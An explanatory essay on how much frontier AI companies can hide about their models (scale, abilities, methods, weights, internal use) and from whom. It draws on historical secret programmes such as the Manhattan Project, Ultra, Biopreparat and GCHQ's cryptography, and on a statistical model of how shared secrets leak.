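# How much of a frontier AI programme can be kept secret, and what outsiders can see

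## What a frontier AI programme could hide, and from whom

In November 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). METR based this estimate partly on models that the public had never seen.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. Most research on such models now happens inside these companies, which decide how much of it to publish. They used to publish more. When OpenAI described GPT-3 in 2020, it gave the model's size and the amount of text and computing used to train it. Three years later, OpenAI left all of that out of its GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety. Governments have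 written rules, and companies have made promises, that depend on what the newest models can do. Whether anyone can hold a company to them depends on how much of its most advanced work the company, or a military working with it, can conceal.

### Six kinds of secret

A programme has at least six things worth hiding: its existence, its scale, its models' abilities, its methods, its models' weights, and how people use the models. An outsider can know about one of these and know little about another.

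OpenAI and Anthropic could not hide the existence of their AI programmes, since both companies sell the results. A single model is easier to hide. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026, and a fourth that dates from 2022. A military may want to hide the existence of its whole project.

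Scale mostly means compute, the processing power that goes into training or running a model. Engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. They often count stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would give the same processing power. For the main stage of training, a rule of thumb ties compute to the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute (FLOP) ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

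The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a token is a word or part of a word. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A rival who learns any two of these quantities can work out the third, and one who also knows the number of chips can tell roughly how long the training took. This helps explain why companies guard them together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, lets outside reviewers publish almost any criticism but bars them from disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size.

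A company can reveal what a model can do without releasing the model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's leading school mathematics competition. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) used it as an example of an internal model, meaning one that a company's staff use or test but that has not been released. Outsiders knew about the model's mathematics result but very little else about it.

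A company's methods are how it prepares its data, designs its models and trains them. In November 2026, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that an exact account of what was speeding up Anthropic's AI development would be commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

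Weights are a different sort of secret, because a thief who copied them could run the model immediately, without necessarily knowing how to train its successor. Millions of people may use a model every day while its weights stay on the company's servers. The exception is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download.

A company can also hide how it uses its models. In 2025, Google had an internal coding assistant, trained on its proprietary data, that it did not sell. Even a released model can do more inside the company than outside it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that AI companies run their models on vastly more compute than customers can afford. Someone who has tested the public version thoroughly may still have little idea what the company can do with the model.

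### Five audiences

Outsiders have different ways of getting these facts. The public depends on released models, company statements and the press. Legislators can compel testimony and documents, so they are partly choosing not to know. For example, thezvi, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Outside experts can test whatever is on sale, and a few see more by agreeing to keep it confidential.

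Rival companies have an advantage over all of these groups because they are doing the same work. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A competitor that close can infer a good deal about a hidden model from its own unreleased ones. Foreign intelligence services can hack and recruit insiders, and may care more about weights and methods than about anything a company might announce.

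A secret can therefore hold against one audience and fail against another, as these four cases show.

| What was secret | Kind of secret | Who stayed in the dark | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American atomic bomb project, 1942–45 | Existence | Most of Congress | Soviet intelligence |
| How OpenAI's researchers designed their models, 2023 | Methods | The public | A hacker who broke into OpenAI's internal communications |
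| Test scores of Anthropic's unreleased models, autumn 2026 | Abilities | The public, until 5 November | METR |
| What was driving Anthropic's speed-up, autumn 2026 | Methods | The public, even after 5 November | METR, in part |

AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* uses the atomic bomb to argue that a company concealing its best system mainly keeps its own country's public uninformed, because a capable foreign intelligence service will find out anyway. One case cannot establish a rule, but it does show that keeping a programme secret from a country's own legislature is poor evidence that it is secret from a foreign adversary. The 2023 break-in that AI Frontiers describes is a weaker example, since the hacker had no known ties to a foreign government.

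### From chips to release

Each step in making a frontier model lets a different group of people in on part of the secret.

The company starts by buying or renting chips, often in the hundreds of thousands. Chip makers, cloud providers, builders, electricity suppliers and lenders all learn something about the scale of the programme, but none of them needs to know what the chips will train. The buildings are also visible to anyone who looks.

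Companies get training data by copying text and code from the web, licensing archives from publishers, and paying contractors to write and grade examples. Website owners can see the copying in their server logs. A contractor who spends months writing chemistry problems, for example, can guess which skill the company wants to improve, but sees only a small part of the work.

Training has two main parts. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and software adjusts the weights after each batch to make the right token more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, and the software strengthens whatever led to good scores. Very few outsiders learn anything about this stage, including when it starts. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model from November to January to improve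 security and alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend). The technology blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, objected that no outsider had seen the original date and that none would see the new one. In October, however, Anthropic's prospectus for investors had already disclosed a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Tech Trenches takes that as reason to believe that something was postponed, but notes that the dates still come only from Anthropic. The company has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which should protect the weights and probably also reduces the number of employees who can watch a run.

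Staff then test the finished model, and sometimes outsiders do too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models for a risk report in 2026. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the report. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests some models before release, under voluntary arrangements.

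Companies may use a new capability internally well before the public hears about it. The disclosure lag is the time between a capability first existing and outsiders learning of it. AI Futures Project guesses that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists. At least one case roughly fits this guess. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei says Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

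The number of employees who know during those months varies, and each of them could talk. Anthropic promises to share its full risk reports with at least 200 staff, and lightly redacted ones with everyone who has regular clearance. The AI Futures Project expects fewer people to know as models improve, until only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff know what the latest system can do. More capable models would make this easier, because the research would need fewer people.

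Once a model is released, anyone can examine its abilities, including rivals. The company usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's test results and safety measures. It can still keep the model's scale, methods and weights secret, as is the case for most of the leading American models.

### Capability thresholds, and who decides

Much of what companies have promised to disclose or do depends on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in advance, at which a model needs new safeguards, reporting or restrictions. All three leading companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, but they set it at different levels.

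Anthropic's version, in the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is progress at twice the fastest extended pace Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI, where automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If compute normally grows threefold in a year and the efficiency of methods also grows threefold, a normal year's progress is a factor of 9, and a doubled year's is 9 × 9, or 81. This is much harder to reach than a doubling of each researcher's output.

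OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) sets its "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement higher than Anthropic's. One way for a model to reach it is to produce a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) has a level for models whose use has substantially accelerated AI progress over historical rates, but it gives no number. The same speed-up could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold and fall well short of OpenAI's, while Google DeepMind would have to judge whether it was substantial.

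Lawmakers have tended to prefer measures they can count, such as training compute. The European Union's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as potentially posing systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about thirty times the figure for GPT-3. Its developer must then notify the European Commission. Ten thousand H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would reach that total in about a month. A developer can calculate the total before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But better methods produce more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to ability over time.

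Under the AI Act, the Commission can itself designate a model as having systemic risk, but companies decide whether their own models have crossed the voluntary thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk assessments, then inform the board and a separate oversight trust. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. Google DeepMind relies on governance bodies within Google.

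The company's judgement also determines when outsiders get to look. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that Anthropic judges to have crossed the automated-research threshold. When it concludes that an internal model is significantly riskier than its predecessors, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion, however long the model has already been in use.

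Events in November 2026 showed how much judgement this can involve. On 9 November Anthropic published the system card for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and wrote that it did not think the model met the threshold but was uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus, it announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because the determination rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and the policy allows for expected as well as observed acceleration. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

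In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July were already past the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it in July. The margin is so thin that an outsider would need the underlying data to form a view. The November decision is even harder to check, because it depends on forecasts, and the prospectus does not identify the future models or give the acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR had access to forecasts of this kind, but Anthropic's redactions prevented it from passing them on.

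## What secret military programmes kept hidden in the past

Outsiders can rarely measure a disclosure lag while a secret still holds, but historians have used declassified files and memoirs to measure it afterwards for several programmes that governments once hid from nearly everyone. The largest had more than a hundred thousand workers and the smallest only a handful of mathematicians. The useful questions about each programme are how many people took part, how long the secret lasted, who was fooled and what revealed it.

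### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms can split, and physicists in several countries soon realised that this process, called fission, might power a bomb. President Franklin Roosevelt approved a full American effort in March 1942 and demanded "absolute secrecy" in a short note (Wellerstein, in *Documents from Restricted Data*). Officials came to read this as an order to hide even the fact that there was a secret. The Army took charge that summer, and General Leslie Groves ran the project from September.

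The order was hard to carry out because the project was enormous. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses personnel records to put peak employment at 125,310, in June 1944. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the project's plant and payroll to those of the American car industry. Most of the workers were building or running two industrial sites: Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which separated the explosive form of uranium, and Hanford in Washington State, which made plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where physicists designed the bomb, had a couple of thousand staff at most. Turnover was also high, at about 20% a month among construction crews at Hanford. Wellerstein estimates that some 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, or about one American in 250.

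Groves kept this workforce quiet mainly by telling it very little. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, employees were allowed only the information their jobs required, and managers divided up blueprints and purchases so that few people saw how the parts fitted together. Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio, according to Atomic Archive. When the Army could not hide something, it lied about it. After the first test explosion, on 16 July 1945, the commander of a nearby air base told newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up.

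These compartments probably slowed the work. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that because of them, scientists realised too late that they could produce enough uranium-235 for a bomb, which they could have had eighteen months earlier. Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics, and nobody can test his figure. Milder critics also worried about delays. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining that the policy made a very difficult job harder.

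The Manhattan Project's official historians counted more than 1,500 cases of loose talk and other leaks, roughly one for every 320 people who worked there. Most seem to have been careless rather than deliberate, judging by the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). In 1943, several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

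*The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks* (Wellerstein, 2013) ranks a newspaper column of March 1944 as the worst. After a holiday in New Mexico, John Raper of the *Cleveland Press* wrote about a guarded city called Los Alamos. He gave its population as 5,000 to 6,000, named the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge, and mentioned reports of tremendous explosions and a rumour that Oppenheimer was developing a beam to stop aircraft engines. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

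As far as historians know, neither Germany nor Japan followed the story up, and Wellerstein attributes the project's success partly to luck. The press also cooperated. In 1943 the Office of Censorship, which relied on voluntary compliance, asked editors to print nothing about atomic energy or certain elements, including uranium and plutonium. Gizmodo reproduces the list. Many editors must have learned from the request which subjects were sensitive.

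### What Congress and Truman knew

The project's leaders had a particular reason to fear Congress. Wellerstein explains that Congress could have cut off the project's money, while the Germans probably could not have stopped it even if they had known about it. By February 1945, Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, was warning his superior that legislators were getting restless (Patterson (1945), *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). The money had come out of general Army funds. In closed sessions, Patterson and General George Marshall had told a few members that the sums were so large because of a secret project. Patterson had also disclosed that it had cost $1.2 billion so far, but had declined to answer further questions. Constituents were writing to their representatives about waste and expensive housing at the sites.

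One member, Albert Engel, threatened to demand an investigation. He had heard gossip that scientists had sold the president on a scheme for "breaking down the atom", and that a barrel of the product would destroy Berlin and keep it burning for a year. This was the central secret of the war, but Engel found it too far-fetched to believe. Patterson proposed to show him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, and expected this to satisfy him for the time being. Engel eventually cooperated.

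Harry Truman had also come close. In June 1943, as a senator leading an inquiry into defence spending, he asked about land purchases at Hanford, then dropped the matter when the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, asked him to. He wrote to a friend that July that the land was for a plant connected with a secret weapon and a terrific explosion, but he seems to have learned little more, even as vice-president. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* goes slightly too far in saying that he was unaware the project existed until Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. His first full briefing came on 25 April 1945, when he was already president and the first test was less than three months away. Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* notes that it took 45 minutes at most.

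### What the Soviet Union knew

Joseph Stalin knew about the bomb long before Truman did, and one of the clues was the lack of papers on uranium fission in scientific journals. In 1940 a committee of American scientists had persuaded most of their colleagues to hold back such papers. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin that recent journals from the United States, Britain and Germany did not mention fission at all. He concluded that scientists there were working on it in secret, and he urged Stalin to start a Soviet effort. *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (Pais, 1990) describes the letter, which a Moscow newspaper first printed in full in 1988.

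Flerov could tell only that something was going on, not how large it was or how far it had got. German journals were as silent as American ones, yet Germany never came close to a bomb. Moscow also knew of the British and American efforts before Flerov's letter. Soviet intelligence had learned of them soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg in *Bomb geographies*. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, said only that the letter may have played some role in Stalin's decision, late in 1942, to begin a small programme. An archive's summary of a wartime letter by Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports.

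Flerov's reasoning also depended on physicists having published freely before. Frontier AI companies already keep most of their methods secret, so an outsider would have trouble noticing if they stopped publishing about one more. People with the right training could also find other clues. Seven Indian scientists who toured the United States in early 1945 asked to see the uranium plant in Tennessee, and told alarmed officials that they had deduced what it was for.

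Spies provided far more detail. Counterintelligence agents found Soviet sources in the project's Berkeley and Chicago laboratories during the war, but did not discover those at Los Alamos until after the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee on the British team there, passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. According to the Department of Energy, Theodore Hall, a young American physicist who contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944, sent material that supplemented and confirmed what Fuchs had provided. This mattered because Soviet officials worried that the Americans were feeding them false designs. *Spies* (2009), by John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev, estimates that Soviet intelligence obtained about 10,000 pages from the project. Russia's foreign intelligence service released a selection of its wartime files in 1992, and Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Atomic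 Espionage During World War II* (1998) notes how detailed they were.

The Manhattan Project's security staff thought they had kept its secrets, and in 1944 its internal historians wrote that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. Aftergood (2014) reported this passage in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* when the government declassified it. Los Alamos National Laboratory now counts four wartime spies at the site, and the fourth, an Army technician named Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019. The people best placed to judge whether the secret had held were wrong, so a company's assurance that it has found no theft also deserves some caution.

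On 24 July 1945 Truman told Stalin, as casually as he could, that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about it but had done surprisingly little in response. According to Golovin, real work on the Soviet bomb began after the war in Europe ended, about four years after the first intelligence reports.

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the American test and sooner than American intelligence had predicted. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that without espionage the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than it did. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), is not sure that spying saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, though he accepts that the spying spared them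 a lot of uncertainty.

One of Golovin's stories gives another reason to be careful about estimating how much time espionage saved. In 1949 Kurchatov brought a nickel-plated ball of plutonium to the Kremlin, and Stalin asked how many more there were. There were none, because the ball held all the plutonium the country had. If the supply of plutonium limited the programme's speed, having the bomb's design early can have saved only a limited amount of time. But the spies had also sent information about producing plutonium, so espionage still saved some time. Between one and three years seems reasonable, though this is a judgement rather than a calculated figure.

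### Ultra, Biopreparat and the stealth fighter

Britain could hide its wartime codebreaking for much longer than the atomic bomb stayed secret, partly because codebreaking, unlike the bomb, could be used without revealing that it existed. Ultra was the name for intelligence the British got by deciphering high-grade enemy messages, above all those from the German Enigma machine. Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. From 1940 the British read Enigma traffic at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London. By January 1945 nearly 10,000 people worked there and at its outstations.

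Germany never found out that Britain was reading its Enigma messages. Its navy investigated the safety of its ciphers more than once after suspicious losses of submarines and supply ships, but each time it blamed something other than the ciphers. British commanders helped protect the secret by making sure there was another plausible source, such as a reconnaissance flight, for what they knew. After the war, the staff at Bletchley Park kept quiet for almost thirty years, and historians wrote long accounts of the fighting that left out Ultra, the intelligence from the decrypts. A French intelligence officer, Gustave Bertrand, described the Enigma work in a book in 1973, and F. W. Winterbotham's *The Ultra Secret* brought the story to a wide public in 1974. The Soviet Union had known since the war, because John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley in 1942 and 1943, gave decrypts to Soviet intelligence.

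The Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme in peacetime. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons. The following year it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines, to expand the programme under cover. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later put its staff at more than 30,000. Weapons plants and vaccine plants both use fermenters, so foreign governments could not be sure from overhead photographs what a plant was for.

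The best early clue to the Soviet biological weapons programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the facility, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and leading expert on biological weapons, talked to Soviet doctors in the 1980s and found the meat explanation plausible. His team was finally able to visit the city in 1992. They mapped where the victims had lived and worked, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. They published the result in *Science* in 1994.

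By then insiders had already settled the question. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much bigger than Western governments had suspected. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, 19 years after Biopreparat's founding and 13 years after the accident. For ten of those 13 years, outsiders had good grounds for suspicion but could not agree on what had happened.

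The US Air Force failed to hide the existence of the F-117, the first combat aircraft designed entirely around evading radar, but it did hide the aircraft's shape. Lockheed won the contract in November 1978, and the Air Force did not acknowledge the aircraft until November 1988. Newspapers were writing about a stealth fighter long before then. When one crashed in California in July 1986, the Air Force sealed off the site and refused to identify the aircraft, but reporters guessed correctly what it was. A toy company's kit of the supposed "F-19", released that year, still got the shape wrong, with smooth curves instead of the real aircraft's flat panels. The Air Force eventually acknowledged the aircraft partly because it wanted to fly it in daylight.

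The theory behind those panels had never been secret. In 1962 Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, published a way to calculate how radio waves scatter from edges, and Soviet designers could have read it in the original. The US Air Force translated it in 1971, and a Lockheed engineer, Denys Overholser, saw that it could predict how an aircraft would look on radar. Ben Rich, who ran the Lockheed division responsible for the panels, tells this story in his memoir *Skunk Works* (1994).

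### Codes that outsiders reinvented

Some secrets end because an outsider makes the same discovery. The time between the two discoveries is then a fairly reliable measure of how far ahead the secret programme was. The best examples come from cryptography.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis, of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, proved in an internal paper that in principle they did not need to. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes only their product, n. The sender converts a message, written as a number m, into

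c = mⁿ mod n

which means the remainder when mⁿ is divided by n. Someone who knows p and q can quickly recover m from c. For anyone else, with the methods of the time and large enough primes, the calculation would have taken impossibly long. In January 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, wrote up a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

American academics knew nothing of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's, in November 1976. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a method closely related to Cocks's in April 1977. GCHQ was therefore ahead by six years and ten months on the idea and by about three years on the working methods, but it made little use of the lead. It did not reveal publicly that it had been first until December 1997, almost 28 years after Ellis's paper.

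IBM and the American National Security Agency (NSA) kept a way of attacking ciphers secret for longer. In the 1970s IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which became the US government's cipher for unclassified data. By 1974 its designers knew about the attack, now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and compares them. In a weak cipher, some differences between the encrypted versions appear more often than they would by chance, and these reveal parts of the key. IBM designed DES to resist the attack but, after discussions with the NSA, did not explain how.

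Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES, confirmed in 1994 that IBM had known about it sixteen years before they published. The NSA appears to have known before IBM, so its lead was probably longer. The government had published DES in full in the 1970s, and the design itself contained a clue. Biham and Shamir noticed that DES resisted their attack unusually well, and that small changes to its internal tables made it much weaker. This suggested that someone had planned for the attack, but the pattern was hard to recognise for anyone who did not already know the attack.

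### Rebuilding a bomb from the library

Unlike a cipher, which a mathematician can rediscover by thinking, a weapon also has to be made. In 1964 the American government began testing how far published information alone would take a small team. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from open literature. The laboratory called this the Nth Country Experiment, N being the number of the next country to get the bomb. David Dobson worked on it throughout, first with David Pipkorn and then with Robert Selden. They chose a plutonium design because the simpler uranium one seemed too easy. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's weapons scientists told them what the result would have been.

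Dobson and Selden finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work. Dan Stober, who interviewed them for a 2003 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that the laboratory judged that their bomb would have worked, with a force comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Unlike the scientists at Los Alamos, the two knew that a bomb was possible and had access to two decades of publications. These included the Smyth Report, a general history of the Manhattan Project that the government had issued within a week of Hiroshima. The Department of Energy's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* explains that officials expected releasing some information to make the rest easier to protect. Soviet engineers also found the Smyth Report useful.

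Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi gave the main reply to the experiment in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argue that turning a design into a weapon takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. They drew partly on interviews with American weapons designers, who stressed how much their work depended on experienced judgement, even with powerful computers. They also point out that other countries caught up slowly. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took from January 1947 to October 1952 to build and test its own bomb, and the Soviet Union needed four years even with detailed plans. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that if the skill exists only in people, the world could lose it once those people stop practising.

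Britain and the Soviet Union both had to build reactors and extract plutonium, which could explain much of the delay, so that history does not show how much came from a lack of skill rather than a lack of materials. The Nth Country Experiment does not settle this either, because Dobson and Selden never had to make anything.

Both arguments apply to the methods of frontier AI, but not to a model's weights. Published papers explain roughly how to train a large model, while much of the skill of training one across tens of thousands of chips lies with the people who have done it. Someone who stole the weights would not need to know how to train the model, just as someone who stole a finished bomb would not need to know how to build one.

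### Comparing the cases

| Secret | People | How long it lasted | Who was fooled | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 125,000 at peak | 3 years (1942–45) | The public, most of Congress and, as far as anyone knows, Germany and Japan | Spies, to the Soviet Union; an announcement, to everyone else |
| Ultra | Nearly 10,000 at peak | 34 years (1940–74) | Germany, then historians | A spy, to the Soviet Union; insiders' books, to everyone else |
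| Biopreparat | More than 30,000 | 19 years (1973–92) | The public and some leading experts | An accident, then defectors |
| F-117 | Thousands | 10 years (1978–88) | The public, mainly about its shape | Press reports and a crash, then an announcement |
| GCHQ's public-key cryptography | A handful | 3 to 7 years until rediscovery, 28 until disclosure | Academic cryptographers | Rediscovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis at IBM | A small team, plus the NSA | 16 years until rediscovery, 20 until disclosure | Academic cryptographers | Rediscovery |

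These cases show that thousands of people can work on a secret programme without it soon becoming public. They are weaker evidence of how many people can share the whole secret, since most workers at Oak Ridge and Hanford did not know what they were making.

The programmes in the table are poor evidence of how long secrets usually last. A programme can appear there only once its secret has ended, so a project that began in 1975 and stays hidden for sixty years will be missing until 2035. Historians also seldom write about secrets that failed within weeks, which biases the table in the other direction. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so an average of the column would mean very little.

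Secret military programmes also worked in different circumstances from those of an AI company. The Manhattan Project's official historians thought that patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers had done more for secrecy than the threat of punishment, and the Soviet state could stop its scientists from emigrating. Few academics studied cryptography in the early 1970s, so GCHQ and the NSA had little competition. The leading AI companies are much closer to one another in capability, so a hidden advance in AI methods would probably stay exclusive for much less time than the three to sixteen years that advances in cryptography did.

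The Soviet Union had sources inside both the Manhattan Project and Bletchley Park while the American and British public knew of neither. This fits the AI Futures Project's view that secrecy works better against the public than against foreign intelligence services. However, both cases involve the same adversary, at a time when many Western scientists and officials sympathised with it. Today's intelligence services may find it harder to recruit people who will spy out of conviction.

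## Leaks through staff, accidents and theft

In 2016 the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate how soon someone would reveal a secret shared by many people. He wanted to show that a conspiracy such as a faked Moon landing would have involved too many people to stay hidden. His formula is a useful starting point for thinking about secrecy at AI companies, though its numerical estimates are not very reliable.

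### How long a shared secret lasts

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumes that everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in a given year, deliberately or by accident. If N people know, the chance that the secret has come out by year t is

L(t) = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here (1 − p)^N is the chance that all N people keep the secret for a year, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them does not. The formula treats this chance as a steady yearly rate of exposure. Grimes acknowledged five weeks later, in *Correction* (2016), that this works only if N stays constant. If people join or die, the rate must be integrated over time. The uncorrected version had implied that the chance of a secret having already come out could fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. The correction does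 not affect the cases below, because N is constant in each.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: PRISM, the NSA internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, and solved for p. He used the lowest value, about 4 in a million from PRISM, to favour the conspirators. The FBI case gave a value about 60 times higher.

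| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure, with p from PRISM | Chance of exposure, with p from the FBI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 10% | 97% |
| 130,000 | 3 | 71% | 95% |

The choice of p matters a great deal, and the PRISM value is doubtful. Grimes took N to be 30,000, the NSA's entire staff. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, p would be a hundred times higher, and a secret shared by 50 people would have about a 10% chance of coming out within five years, instead of 0.1%. Hagen (2022) makes this criticism in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* and adds that the Tuskegee researchers had published their results in medical journals, so their study was hardly a normal secret. Like any list of past secrets, Grimes's sample also leaves out those that held, which pushes p up. He thinks his cautious choices elsewhere more than make up for this.

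The formula also assumes that a single leak ends a secret, but the Manhattan Project had roughly a thousand times as many recorded leaks per person as Grimes's p would suggest, and the public still did not find out. PRISM is another counterexample. Hagen points out that the AT&T technician Mark Klein and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney had all warned about NSA surveillance years before Snowden, with little effect.

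Leaks are not independent either. A quarrel over safety can prompt several employees to speak out at once. A badly configured server can also expose a secret that every employee has kept. Finally, the formula covers only public exposure. A foreign intelligence service needs just one source and has good reason to keep quiet about it, as the Soviet Union did with its spies at Los Alamos.

For small groups, the risk of a leak is roughly N × p × t, where N is the number of people who know, p is each person's chance of leaking per unit of time, and t is how long they have to keep quiet. Halving either N or t therefore roughly halves the risk.

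### What AI companies have let slip

If 5,000 employees share a secret for two months, the formula with Grimes's preferred p gives about a 0.3% chance of exposure. Anthropic had its Mythos model by February 2026, and an accident revealed it to the public on 26 March. That leak alone doesn't show the estimate is wrong, but AI companies have had enough leaks to suggest that 0.3% is far too low.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that close to 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files were publicly searchable because the software behind the company's blog made uploads public unless someone changed a setting. Two security researchers found the files independently. Most were discarded images and logos, but one was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. According to the draft, training was complete and the model was expensive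 to run. The draft described the model as larger than Anthropic's previous best, Claude Opus 4.6, and much better at coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. When the magazine *Fortune* asked about it, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model with a small group of customers.

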